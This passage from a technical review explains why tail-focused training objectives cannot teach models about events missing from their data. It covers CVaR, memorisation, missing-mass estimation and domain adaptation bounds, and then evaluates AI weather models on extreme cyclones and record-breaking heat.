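Even with correct labels, concentrating on the tail can distort a model's probabilities. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, start from the identity

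CVaR = average loss + (1 − α) × (average loss in the tail − average loss outside it).

They split each of these losses into a calibration error and a refinement error, which measures how poorly the predictions distinguish between outcomes. They conclude that minimising CVaR reduces both errors in the tail but makes predictions worse for ordinary cases.

The first term of the identity includes (1 − α) times the loss outside the tail, which cancels the last term. CVaR therefore does not depend on ordinary losses as long as they stay out of the tail. These losses can rise without penalty, but the identity alone does not prove that they will.

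Minimizing CVaR can distort a model's predicted probabilities. Suppose an obstacle appears in 10% of situations and the model always gives the same probability for it. ERM with the logarithmic loss leads to the correct prediction, 10%. CVaR gives more weight to the cases where an obstacle appears, because their losses are in the tail, and raising the predicted probability lowers those losses. The prediction with the lowest CVaR is therefore 10% divided by α, up to a maximum of 50%. The model predicts 25% at α = 40%, and 50% at α = 20% or less.

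CVaR worked better in a simulation by Verma and colleagues. They trained a simple model to predict a disease that affected 20% of an artificial population. Replacing ERM with CVaR reduced the calibration error from 21.1% to 7.5% among people with the disease and from 6.4% to 3.7% overall. However, they defined the tail as the worst 70% of cases, so this was a very mild form of CVaR. The ERM model was also poorly calibrated, which left room for improvement in both groups.

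### What one rare example can teach

Ten animals are too few for a precise estimate of the tail loss, but each may still teach the model something useful. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argues that when data contain many rare kinds of cases, a model has to memorise single examples to reach the lowest possible error. He measures memorisation by how much more likely a model is to label an example correctly when trained with that example than without it.

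Feldman's theorem concerns kinds of example that appear exactly once in the sample. If a model fails to fit some of these examples, its expected error exceeds the best achievable by at least the number it misses times the expected frequency of a kind seen exactly once. Suppose driving situations include 100 kinds that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 kinds that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. A sample of 10,000 will contain about 37 of the more frequent kinds exactly once, and about ten of the others. Fitting the 37 examples prevents errors in 0.37% of future situations, or 3,700 a day for a fleet that meets a million situations a day, while fitting the other ten prevents errors in only 0.001%.

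We can't tell from the sample which examples belong to the more frequent kinds, or whether an odd example is mislabelled. A model therefore has to fit them all to benefit from the useful ones, and DORO and negative tilting can discard useful examples along with the errors. Differential privacy limits memorisation directly. With ε = 0.1, if a model has a 10% chance of labelling an example correctly without training on it, training on it can raise that chance to about 11% at most.

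The argument depends on one example being enough to recognise the rest of its kind. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) tested this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image collections, then comparing networks trained with a particular image to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, removing the most memorised images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The test images that depended most on a single training image usually closely resembled it. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Xiaosen Zheng and Jing Jiang (2022) found that removing the most memorised examples also did more damage than removing random ones on three language tasks.

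A single recording of a horse in daylight may therefore help the car handle similar horses in daylight, but it is much weaker evidence of how the car will handle a horse at night.

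## Why no weighting can reach an event missing from the sample

A tail-aware objective can put weight on horses if the data includes even one recording of a horse. The developers have no recording of an overturned lorry, so there is no example of one whose weight they could raise.

### An objective with no term for the event

Developers calculate all the objectives described so far from the model's losses on the n recorded examples:

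objective = F(loss₁, loss₂, …, lossₙ).

The function F may weight the losses according to class counts, the size of each loss or an adversary's choice, and the weights may change at every training step. The loss on an event missing from the sample is not one of the n inputs to F, so what the model does when that event occurs does not affect the value of the objective.

Suppose two models respond identically to all 10,000 recorded situations, but one brakes for overturned lorries and the other drives into them. They have the same average loss, the same CVaR at any α and the same tilted loss at any t. An L2 penalty may give them different scores, but it contains no information about lorries, so it could just as well favour the model that crashes.

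The formula for importance weights fails for the same reason, since the lorry's weight would be 1/50,000 divided by zero. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recommend importance weighting only if the training distribution covers everything the model will meet in use. For other cases, they split the target distribution into a part that the training data cover and a part that they do not. They use weights for the covered part. For the uncovered part, they take a plain average over extra validation examples, which supply the information missing from the training data.

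Large weights are unreliable even for rare events, so many methods need the target cases to lie where the training distribution has high probability, as *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) warns.

The argument does not apply to methods that calculate losses on cases nobody recorded, such as simulated scenes or the altered examples of Wasserstein DRO.

### Two worlds with the same recordings

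A model may respond correctly to an event that had no effect on its training objective, but no training method can guarantee this from the recordings alone.

Imagine two worlds that differ only in the right response to one kind of event, which has probability p. When this event occurs, the car should stop in the first world and keep going in the second. A sample of n independent recordings misses the event with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the sample misses it, the developers in both worlds could have the same recordings with the same labels, so any training method would give them the same model.

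Let r be the probability that this model stops when the event occurs. Its probability of error is 1 − r in the first world and r in the second, and these add up to 1. Samples that do contain the event can only add to the error, so on average over all samples

error in the first world + error in the second world ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ.

The expected error on the event is therefore at least (1 − p)ⁿ/2 in at least one world. The proof holds for any weights, any network and any amount of computation. It also covers randomized training methods, because r can be any probability.

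Suppose an overturned lorry appears in one of every 50,000 situations (p = 1/50,000) and the sample contains 10,000 situations (n = 10,000). The sample then has an 82% chance of containing no overturned lorry, and the bound is 41%. A fleet that meets 10 million situations meets about 200 overturned lorries, so in one of the worlds it responds wrongly to at least 82 of them on average.

Only a method that chooses at random can keep the error down to 41% in both worlds. If training always produced a car that stops for unfamiliar objects, the car would make no mistakes with lorries in the first world. In the second, it would respond wrongly to all 200 lorries whenever the sample contained none, an average of about 164 over all samples. By the same argument, the bound rises from 41% to 74% if there are ten possible responses instead of two.

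The developers would hardly notice such errors in the model's overall accuracy. An error rate of 41% on one situation in 50,000 adds only 0.0008 percentage points to the overall error rate. A test set of another 10,000 situations would probably contain no lorry either.

More recordings lower the bound, but the number required grows as 1/p.

| Recordings | No example of a 1-in-50,000 event | Bound on the error | No example of a 1-in-500,000 event | Bound on the error |
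|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 82% | 41% | 98% | 49% |
| 50,000 | 37% | 18% | 90% | 45% |
| 150,000 | 5% | 2.5% | 74% | 37% |
| 500,000 | 0.005% | 0.002% | 37% | 18% |

The table assumes independent recordings, but ten recordings from the same stretch of road provide little more variety than one. If the 10,000 recordings came from 1,000 places, with ten from each, and either all or none of the ten showed a lorry, the chance of having no lorry in the sample would be 98% instead of 82%. Once a lorry appears in the sample, weights can affect how the model handles it.

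### Estimating what is missing

The simplest way for developers to estimate how much a sample leaves out is the rule of three. If an event does not occur in n independent observations, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An event with a probability of 3/n would be absent from only about 5% of samples of that size, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, or about 0.05.

With no lorry in 10,000 recordings, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 15 times the true frequency. For a fleet that meets a million situations a day, that could mean anywhere from no lorries to 300 a day. Someone must also think of the event before applying the rule. The rule gives the same limit for an aeroplane landing on the motorway, which is surely much rarer.

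The Good–Turing estimate gives the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds of case absent from the sample, without requiring a list of possible events. It uses the share of recordings that are the only one of their kind. If the developers removed one recording at random, its kind would be missing from the rest only if no other recording showed it. The share of such recordings therefore estimates how often a new situation will be of a kind the sample lacks.

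If the developers sorted the 10,000 recordings into fine-grained kinds and found 40 kinds with exactly one recording, the estimated missing mass would be 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The fleet would then meet about 4,000 situations a day of kinds missing from its data. The two-worlds argument extends to all these kinds together. If the right response to each kind were equally likely to be "stop" or "keep going", independently of everything in the sample, any model would be wrong in about half of these situations.

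The estimate depends on how the developers sort the recordings into kinds. With only the three kinds "ordinary", "fog" and "animal", no kind has exactly one recording, so the estimated missing mass is zero even though overturned lorries are missing. If every recording counted as its own kind, the estimate would be 100%. Whichever kinds they chose, the developers could not learn from the estimate that an overturned lorry is among the missing kinds, or how a car should respond to one.

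*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass with a small relative error for every distribution, even with very large samples. The proof uses pairs of distributions that differ in how they divide a small amount of probability between the last kind in the sample and the first kind missing from it. Both can produce the same sample, but the missing mass is 1.4 times as large under one as under the other.

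The theorem does not rule out useful estimates. It guarantees only a relative error above 0.01%, with a probability above 0.01%, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the largest values for which it holds. Good–Turing also becomes accurate in relative terms as the sample grows if the distribution has a heavy tail, with many rare kinds that together have substantial probability. Mossel and Ohannessian prove a similar impossibility result for the chance that the next measurement will exceed every earlier one, such as the strongest wind on record. Estimating that chance requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, such as those made in extreme value theory, which a later section covers.

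### When the model is used somewhere else

The lorry is missing by chance, so enough recordings from the same roads would eventually include one. More recording doesn't help when an event never happens where the data is collected. A fleet that records only in Australia will never film a wild moose, so the two-worlds bound for moose stays at 50%.

Domain adaptation is the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* what the two distributions must have in common for this to work. They allowed the training method to use labelled examples from the first distribution and unlabelled examples from the second, such as Swedish road videos without the right response.

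*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states a theorem about models trained on data from one place and used in another. The theorem assumes that the right response to any given situation is the same in both places, and that some model of the chosen type does well in both. Even under these favourable assumptions, for any training method and any number of examples, there is a task on which the trained model has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more in the second place. Unlabelled videos do not remove the problem, because a moose looks the same whether the right response is to stop or to keep going.

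A model can also fail on new situations that resemble the old ones. In an example from the same work, the training cases lie at 1, 3, 5 and so on along a line, and the right answer for all of them is "no". The model is then used on cases at 2, 4, 6 and so on, where the right answer is "yes". Every new case except perhaps the last lies between two training cases, but a model that fits the training cases with a single cutoff gets nearly every new case wrong.

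Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that domain adaptation can remain hard even if nothing is missing from the training distribution. Suppose half of all possible situations require the car to stop and half require it to keep going. The fleet records both halves equally, but the cars will be used in a new location where only one half occurs. Each situation there is twice as common as in the training distribution, so no importance weight exceeds 2. One labelled recording from the new location would reveal the right response for all situations there.

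With only unlabelled recordings from the new location, the developers learn nothing until a recording shows a situation that is also in the training data. If there are N possible situations, this typically takes a number of recordings proportional to √N, for the same reason that a fairly small group of people often includes two with the same birthday. For an error of at most 10% and a 10% chance of failure, Ben-David and Urner's lower bound is √(0.6N) recordings in total, or about 775,000 if there are a trillion possible situations.

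This bound assumes that one situation reveals nothing about others, but on real roads similar situations usually require similar responses. Ben-David and Urner also prove a bound for this case. Suppose 20 measurements, each between 0 and 1, describe every situation, and situations with different right answers are always at least a third apart. The minimum is then about 810,000 recordings, and it rises to about 850 billion with 40 measurements. These are worst cases, and real road scenes have far more structure than the theorem assumes. Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which most of the recordings can be unlabelled, which makes them much cheaper to collect.

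Their results require every situation in use to have some minimum frequency in training. If a situation has no probability in training, the training distribution does not define the right response to it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the probability of a label given such a situation can take any value without changing the training distribution. They therefore measure the difference between two places by pairing situations in one with nearby situations in the other and comparing the labels. This requires labelled examples from both places, and their error bound also assumes that the model's output changes only gradually between nearby situations.

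Perhaps the model could at least report that it does not know the answer, for example by giving a set of possible responses that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that, without labelled examples from the place of use, any method that meets this guarantee for every possible labelling must sometimes give sets that are nearly useless. For a 90% guarantee, the sets in the worst case contain on average at least 90% of all possible responses.

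### How a model can still respond correctly

The two-worlds argument treats both worlds as possible, but developers know things that are not in their recordings. Few would take seriously a world where a car should drive into an overturned lorry. If they give that world a probability of 1% and build a car that stops, its expected error is 1% of 82%, or about 0.8%, instead of 41%. A police officer's hand signal that the fleet has never recorded is harder, because it could plausibly mean either "stop" or "go".

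The developers cannot confirm this kind of knowledge from the recordings, since both worlds would produce them equally often. They also have to put the knowledge into the model, for example with simulated lorries or a rule about large objects, because reweighting the existing recordings cannot add it.

A model may respond correctly even without such help because it uses the same parameters for many situations. The linear model from an earlier section, with two parameters and one training example, shows how this works. Let the first input be 1 if there is an object on the road, the second be 1 if the object is moving, and the output be the braking force. The training example is a moving animal, with inputs 1 and 1 and a target force of 2. An overturned lorry does not move, so its inputs are 1 and 0.

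The parameters (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit the animal perfectly, but they give braking forces of 1, 2 and 5 respectively for the lorry. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), so the car brakes half as hard for the lorry as for the animal. Training without any recording of a lorry therefore still produces some braking, which is better than none.

Giving the animal more weight can also increase the braking force for the lorry. If training stops when the parameters have only reached (0.25, 0.25), the force for the lorry is 0.25. A larger weight would bring the parameters closer to (1, 1) in the same number of steps. But with small steps, no weight can raise the force for the lorry above 1, and the data contain no evidence of whether 1 is enough.

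### Extra weight on similar cases

Putting more weight on rare cases may therefore help with absent ones, if both require the same response. An example from Ben David and colleagues shows how much depends on this condition. Situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the training data cover the line evenly. The right answer in the training data is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" elsewhere. The model can only answer "yes" below some cutoff and "no" above it, and all the situations in which it is used lie between 0.9 and 1.

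Plain training puts the cutoff at 0.7, which gives the wrong answer for 10% of the training cases. If the right answer in use is "yes", as in the training data, this model is wrong every time. Putting all the weight on training cases above 0.9 moves the cutoff to 1 and removes every error. But if the right answer in use is "no", the plain model is always right, and the same weighting makes it always wrong. The training data are the same in both tasks, so the developers cannot use them to decide whether to apply the weights.

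Something similar could happen on the road. If many of the fleet's rare recordings showed plastic bags, which a car can safely drive through, giving them extra weight might teach the model to keep driving when an unfamiliar object is ahead.

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a whole group is missing. They used the data sets that Sagawa and colleagues had used for group DRO, along with several others. They deleted one group at a time from the training and validation data but kept every group in the test data. The table gives accuracy on the worst test group, averaged over the choice of deleted group.

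| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.0% | 39.0% | 7.5% |
| Group DRO | 42.3% | 67.8% | 34.3% |
| Logit adjustment using group labels | 75.3% | 57.4% | 55.0% |
| Compositional risk minimisation | 78.7% | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| Group DRO with no group deleted | 87.3% | 91.0% | 57.0% |

Group DRO was no better than ERM on Waterbirds, but much better on CelebA and MultiNLI. These gains do not show that it helped with the deleted groups, because the worst test group may be one that remained in the training data. For example, if Mahajan and colleagues deleted a group of women from CelebA, the few blond men were still there, and group DRO could give them more weight.

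Logit adjustment beat ERM by 32 points on Waterbirds, which is better evidence that correcting for rare groups can help with absent ones. If the deleted group is waterbirds on land, the data still contain landbirds on water, and giving these more influence makes a water background a less reliable clue to the type of bird. Training then pushes the network to rely more on the bird itself, which also helps it recognise a waterbird on land.

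Mahajan and colleagues' own method, compositional risk minimisation, did best because it adds an assumption about how attributes combine. They assume that the logarithm of an image's probability is the sum of one term for the bird and one for the background, apart from a constant. The terms for a missing combination then follow from three recorded ones:

waterbird on land = waterbird on water + landbird on land − landbird on water.

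The water and landbird terms cancel, leaving one term for the waterbird and one for land. If the assumption is true, only one world is possible. In the driving example, developers could combine examples of animals in clear weather, fog without animals, and clear weather without animals to predict how an animal in fog would look.

Mahajan and colleagues also prove that this works only for combinations that such sums can produce. If the data contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the method could not separate the bird from its background. It also could not handle an overturned lorry, because no recording contains one. The assumption may also be wrong for real images. On NICO++, a collection with 360 groups, the method reached only 40.3%, against 35.3% for ERM, with a standard error of 4.3 points.

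The largest comparison of training methods, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), found no benefit from balancing the data when attributes were missing from the training set. It covered over 10,000 models trained with 20 methods on 12 data sets. Balancing the data for the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where the data contained misleading correlations and by 11.9 points where the classes were uneven. Balancing lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on three data sets whose test images had attributes missing from training, such as new backgrounds.

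This evidence is weaker than it seems because the methods had no attribute labels and could balance only the classes. On two of the three data sets, inverse-frequency weights gave exactly the same accuracy as ERM, 76.8% and 27.7%, probably because the classes were the same size, which made all the weights equal. CVaR is a better test because it does not depend on class sizes. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 43.3% over the three data sets, compared with 46.5% for ERM.

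Yang and colleagues found consistent gains in worst-group accuracy when they pretrained the networks on larger and more varied image collections. Those collections may well have included kinds of images that were missing from the later training data. Mahajan and colleagues also used pretrained networks, so the groups they deleted may not have been entirely new to the models. A stricter test removes the event from everything the model learns from, as researchers have done with strong tropical cyclones in weather forecasting.

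## Tests with extreme weather left out of the training data

Weather forecasting suits this kind of test because the records go back decades and the extremes are easy to measure. Researchers can rank cyclones by the air pressure at their centres, remove those beyond a chosen strength from the training data, and know exactly which storms the model has not been trained on. They can also compare the model with physics-based forecasts, which calculate changes in the atmosphere from equations and do not need past examples of a storm to predict one.

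An AI weather model learns to take values such as temperature, wind and pressure on a global grid and predict what they will be six or twelve hours later. Forecasters feed each prediction back into the model to look further ahead. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. Forecasters often run a model many times with small variations to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that indicates how likely each outcome is.

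### Cyclones stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They sorted the data by the lowest sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics, measured in hectopascals (hPa), because lower pressure means a stronger cyclone. They made five training sets and trained five networks on each, starting from different random parameters.

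| Training set | Deletions |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | States with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random | The same number of states, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | States with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | States with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

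In ERA5, a threshold of 988 hPa roughly separates Category 1 and 2 cyclones from those in Categories 3 to 5. The test storms were the 20 cyclones between 2018 and 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly equivalent to Category 5. About 5% of the full training data, or around 2,700 six-hourly states, has pressures this low somewhere in the tropics, so the version trained on all the data had plenty of examples.

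The researchers started forecasts at two stages of each storm, one day before its pressure fell to 988 hPa and one day after. At each stage they used 51 slightly different starting states. With five networks and 20 storms, this gave 5,100 forecasts for each training set and stage.

Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours in 2023, illustrates the results. When the model was trained on the full data set or the set with random deletions, almost all of the 255 forecasts reached a pressure below 970 hPa, although about a day late. When it was trained without strong cyclones, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then strengthening very slowly, with the pressure staying above 980 hPa throughout the five days. These false negatives predicted a moderate Category 3 storm when a Category 5 storm was coming, and nothing in the output indicated that they were wrong.

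The other storms followed the same pattern. Forecasts from the earlier stage had some skill on the first day, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply once the real storm neared 988 hPa. Forecasts from the later stage began with a storm stronger than any in training and predicted it would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the model had become numerically unstable.

The networks trained on data with random deletions did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller amount of data cannot explain the failure. The usual accuracy measures would not have revealed it either. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and they predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well. Errors in cyclone strength hardly affect a global average because cyclones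 occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, a figure cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026).

The reduced data still included very low pressures, because the researchers kept storms outside the tropics, whose pressures often fall below 988 hPa. These storms draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Their pressure and wind speed are also much less closely related than in tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues think this is why these storms did not help the model predict strong tropical cyclones.

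The researchers also checked whether the networks failed because their forecasts broke physical laws. In a real cyclone, the inward pressure force roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. A network can therefore forecast a Category 5 storm fairly well without reproducing the balance, so enforcing it might not make up for the missing examples.

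The experiment tested a large jump, from Category 2 storms to Category 5, so it does not show that a model would fail on a storm only slightly stronger than any in its data. The predicted pressures did fall a little below the 988 hPa limit. The researchers expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they tested only FourCastNet, which takes relatively little computing power to train. Each network still took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

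A model of a different type did better on a similar test. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) developed StormGen, which generates hourly rainfall maps for storms in south-east Texas. They removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data, and then generated 32 continuations from the opening rainfall of each. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

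StormGen had an easier task, however. Tsao and colleagues instructed it to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet received only the current state of the atmosphere. The deletions also targeted combinations of length and intensity, so the remaining data may have included storms that matched the deleted ones in either respect, but not both. The result is better evidence that a model can produce plausible storms beyond its data on request than that it can predict when one will occur.

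### Learning from similar storms elsewhere

FourCastNet did much better when strong cyclones were missing from only one ocean basin. About 51% of the cyclones that Sun and colleagues had removed worldwide were in the Western Pacific, and about 9% were in the North Atlantic. Networks trained without one basin's strong cyclones still predicted that every test storm there would strengthen, and many of the predicted pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, these networks did about as well as networks trained on the full data.

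FourCastNet applied what it had learned from one ocean to another, although it was less accurate overall than when trained on the full data. Because its inputs indirectly reveal location, it could have learned that cyclones in one basin never become very strong. Sun and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of strong cyclones in training may explain the lower accuracy.

Something similar seems to have happened with a real storm in Dubai. In April 2024, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100 km by 100 km square around the city. The highest value for that square in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such rain occurs about once in 150 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 38 to about 140,000 years. Two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, still predicted a peak above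 50 mm five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well.

The models could have extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai, or they could have learned from equally heavy rain elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. The storm was an extratropical cyclone, a common type of storm outside the tropics. Many such cyclones between 20 and 50 degrees north had brought at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. Although the rainfall was a record for Dubai, it was well within the range of the global training data.

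To test the two explanations, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data from 2008 to 2017 in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. The model's forecast for the 2024 event then dropped to just over 30 mm. The model still predicted the right circulation pattern, and its global accuracy hardly changed across 72 test dates. The researchers conclude that the original forecast relied on training examples of heavy rain elsewhere.

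Capping differs from deletion because the extra training taught GraphCast that storms of this type bring at most 30 mm. If the model uses the same parameters for Dubai and other places, this would have lowered the Dubai forecast even if the original model had extrapolated from local rain. The experiment shows that rainfall data from elsewhere affect forecasts for Dubai, but not that GraphCast would have failed without those storms. A full deletion test would have required training GraphCast from scratch, which the researchers considered too expensive. The ocean-basin experiment ran such a test with FourCastNet, so it is stronger evidence that models learn from other regions.

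Together, the two studies show that an event can be a local record without being missing from the training data. In the driving example, a deer may be the first the fleet has filmed in a particular town, but the sample has nine deer from other places, while it has no overturned lorries at all. Developers therefore have to look for similar cases across all their data before they conclude that an event is missing. Those cases also need to have similar causes. FourCastNet learned little about tropical cyclones from storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure.

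Having similar examples in the training data does not guarantee a good forecast. Sun and colleagues selected the five heaviest rainfalls from Dubai-type storms between 2020 and 2023, each with at least 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Another AI model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Its training data were the same for both forecasts, so missing examples cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute much of it to smoothing, in which a model blurs small, intense features.

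### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Individual storms are weak evidence about how AI models handle extremes in general. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers every record set over land outside Antarctica in 2020. A temperature or wind speed counted as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring cells in the same heatwave or storm.

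The comparison covered three AI models (GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather) and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all weather, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except that Pangu-Weather did not beat it on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. The results for 2018 were similar.

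Scoring forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme can favor a model that predicts extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues addressed it by also comparing HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. They also shifted each model's forecasts up or down, which partly corrects for a model whose forecasts are consistently not extreme enough. With these shifts, HRES was also better at distinguishing record-breaking cases from others.

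Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, object that the study compared two different kinds of forecast. The study's AI models produce a single forecast and mostly learn by minimising squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES calculates one possible course of the weather.

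Suppose that, given the weather three days earlier, there is an 80% chance of 36°C and a 20% chance of 42°C, and that the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 37.2°C. A model that minimizes squared error will therefore never forecast a record in this situation, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. A single run of an equally good physics-based model will forecast 42°C one time in five, as often as it happens.

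This explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but it does not fully explain the larger errors on the records that occurred. On days that reach 42°C, the average forecast is always 4.8 degrees too low. If chance determines which outcome the single run gives, the run is exactly right a fifth of the time and 6 degrees too low otherwise. Its root-mean-square error is 5.4 degrees, compared with 4.8 for the average forecast.

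HRES must therefore have had another advantage. It may have been better at identifying which days would break records, or the AI models may have fallen short of the correct average because they could not extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues also found the largest gap in short forecasts, where the outcome is least uncertain and averaging should matter least.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2, two AI models that produce a range of forecasts, on heat records over land in 2022. They scored the forecast probability of a record with the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the record is broken, 0 if not). The table compares the AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and with a version of it that they corrected statistically using past errors. The improvements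 are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction eliminated most cases where the physics-based ensemble missed a record, so many of those misses came from forecasts that were too cool or too similar to one another. The AI models still gave better probabilities than the corrected ensemble.

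These results depend partly on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the starting state of HRES, which has a finer grid than ERA5. The HRES data contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities of records three days ahead. The AI models again performed better when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. Those gains are probably more reliable, since neither AI model had trained directly on the station data.

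Neither study tests only events missing from the training data, because both define records separately for each place and month. A heat record for March can be cooler than an ordinary July day in the same place, and the global training data will usually contain similar temperatures elsewhere too. An AI model can therefore do well on many of these records without the kind of extrapolation that FourCastNet needed for Category 5 cyclones. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

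Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies. They found that AI models mostly do better on temperature extremes within the range of past data and on the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tend to do better on the intensity of events. They conclude that physics-based models still have the advantage on record-breaking events. But only a handful of the studies dealt with records, and almost all of those tested AI models trained on squared error. The review also left out the study by Wessel and colleagues because it had not been peer-reviewed. The review is therefore weak evidence about how AI ensembles handle records.

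Chalumeau and colleagues compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that qualified for scoring, and GenCast did so for 78%. However, both AI models predicted peak winds that were too weak, except in the longest forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data.

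The weak winds may come partly from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates cyclones' maximum winds. Both AI models were trained further on the starting states of HRES, but their wind speeds stayed closer to those in ERA5. Although their cyclones were too weak, both models reproduced the tendency of stronger winds to accompany lower pressure, with a rank correlation of about −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

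The evidence now favours AI ensembles for heat records, though it covers only one year and the margin depends on the reference data. Physics-based forecasts did better on cold and wind records when compared with AI models that give a single forecast, but Wessel and colleagues did not repeat those tests with ensembles. The physics-based ensemble still does better on cyclone strength.

### Changing the loss and changing the data

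Squared error causes the muting, so a different loss can reduce it without adding storms to the training data. WeatherNext 2 trains on the continuous ranked probability score, described earlier for wind forecasts. In the temperature example, this loss rewards a forecast that gives 42°C a probability of 20%. GenCast uses diffusion, which learns to turn random noise into plausible weather, so each run can produce a different outcome. Neither method requires the model to give a single average, so neither needs extra weight on extremes to avoid the muting.

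Even muted forecasts can contain useful information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same statistical method to convert single forecasts from AI and physics-based models into probabilities. After this conversion, AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extreme temperature, wind, rain and pressure in most settings. The thresholds for "extreme" came from past observations, so this result does not establish how the models handle unprecedented events.

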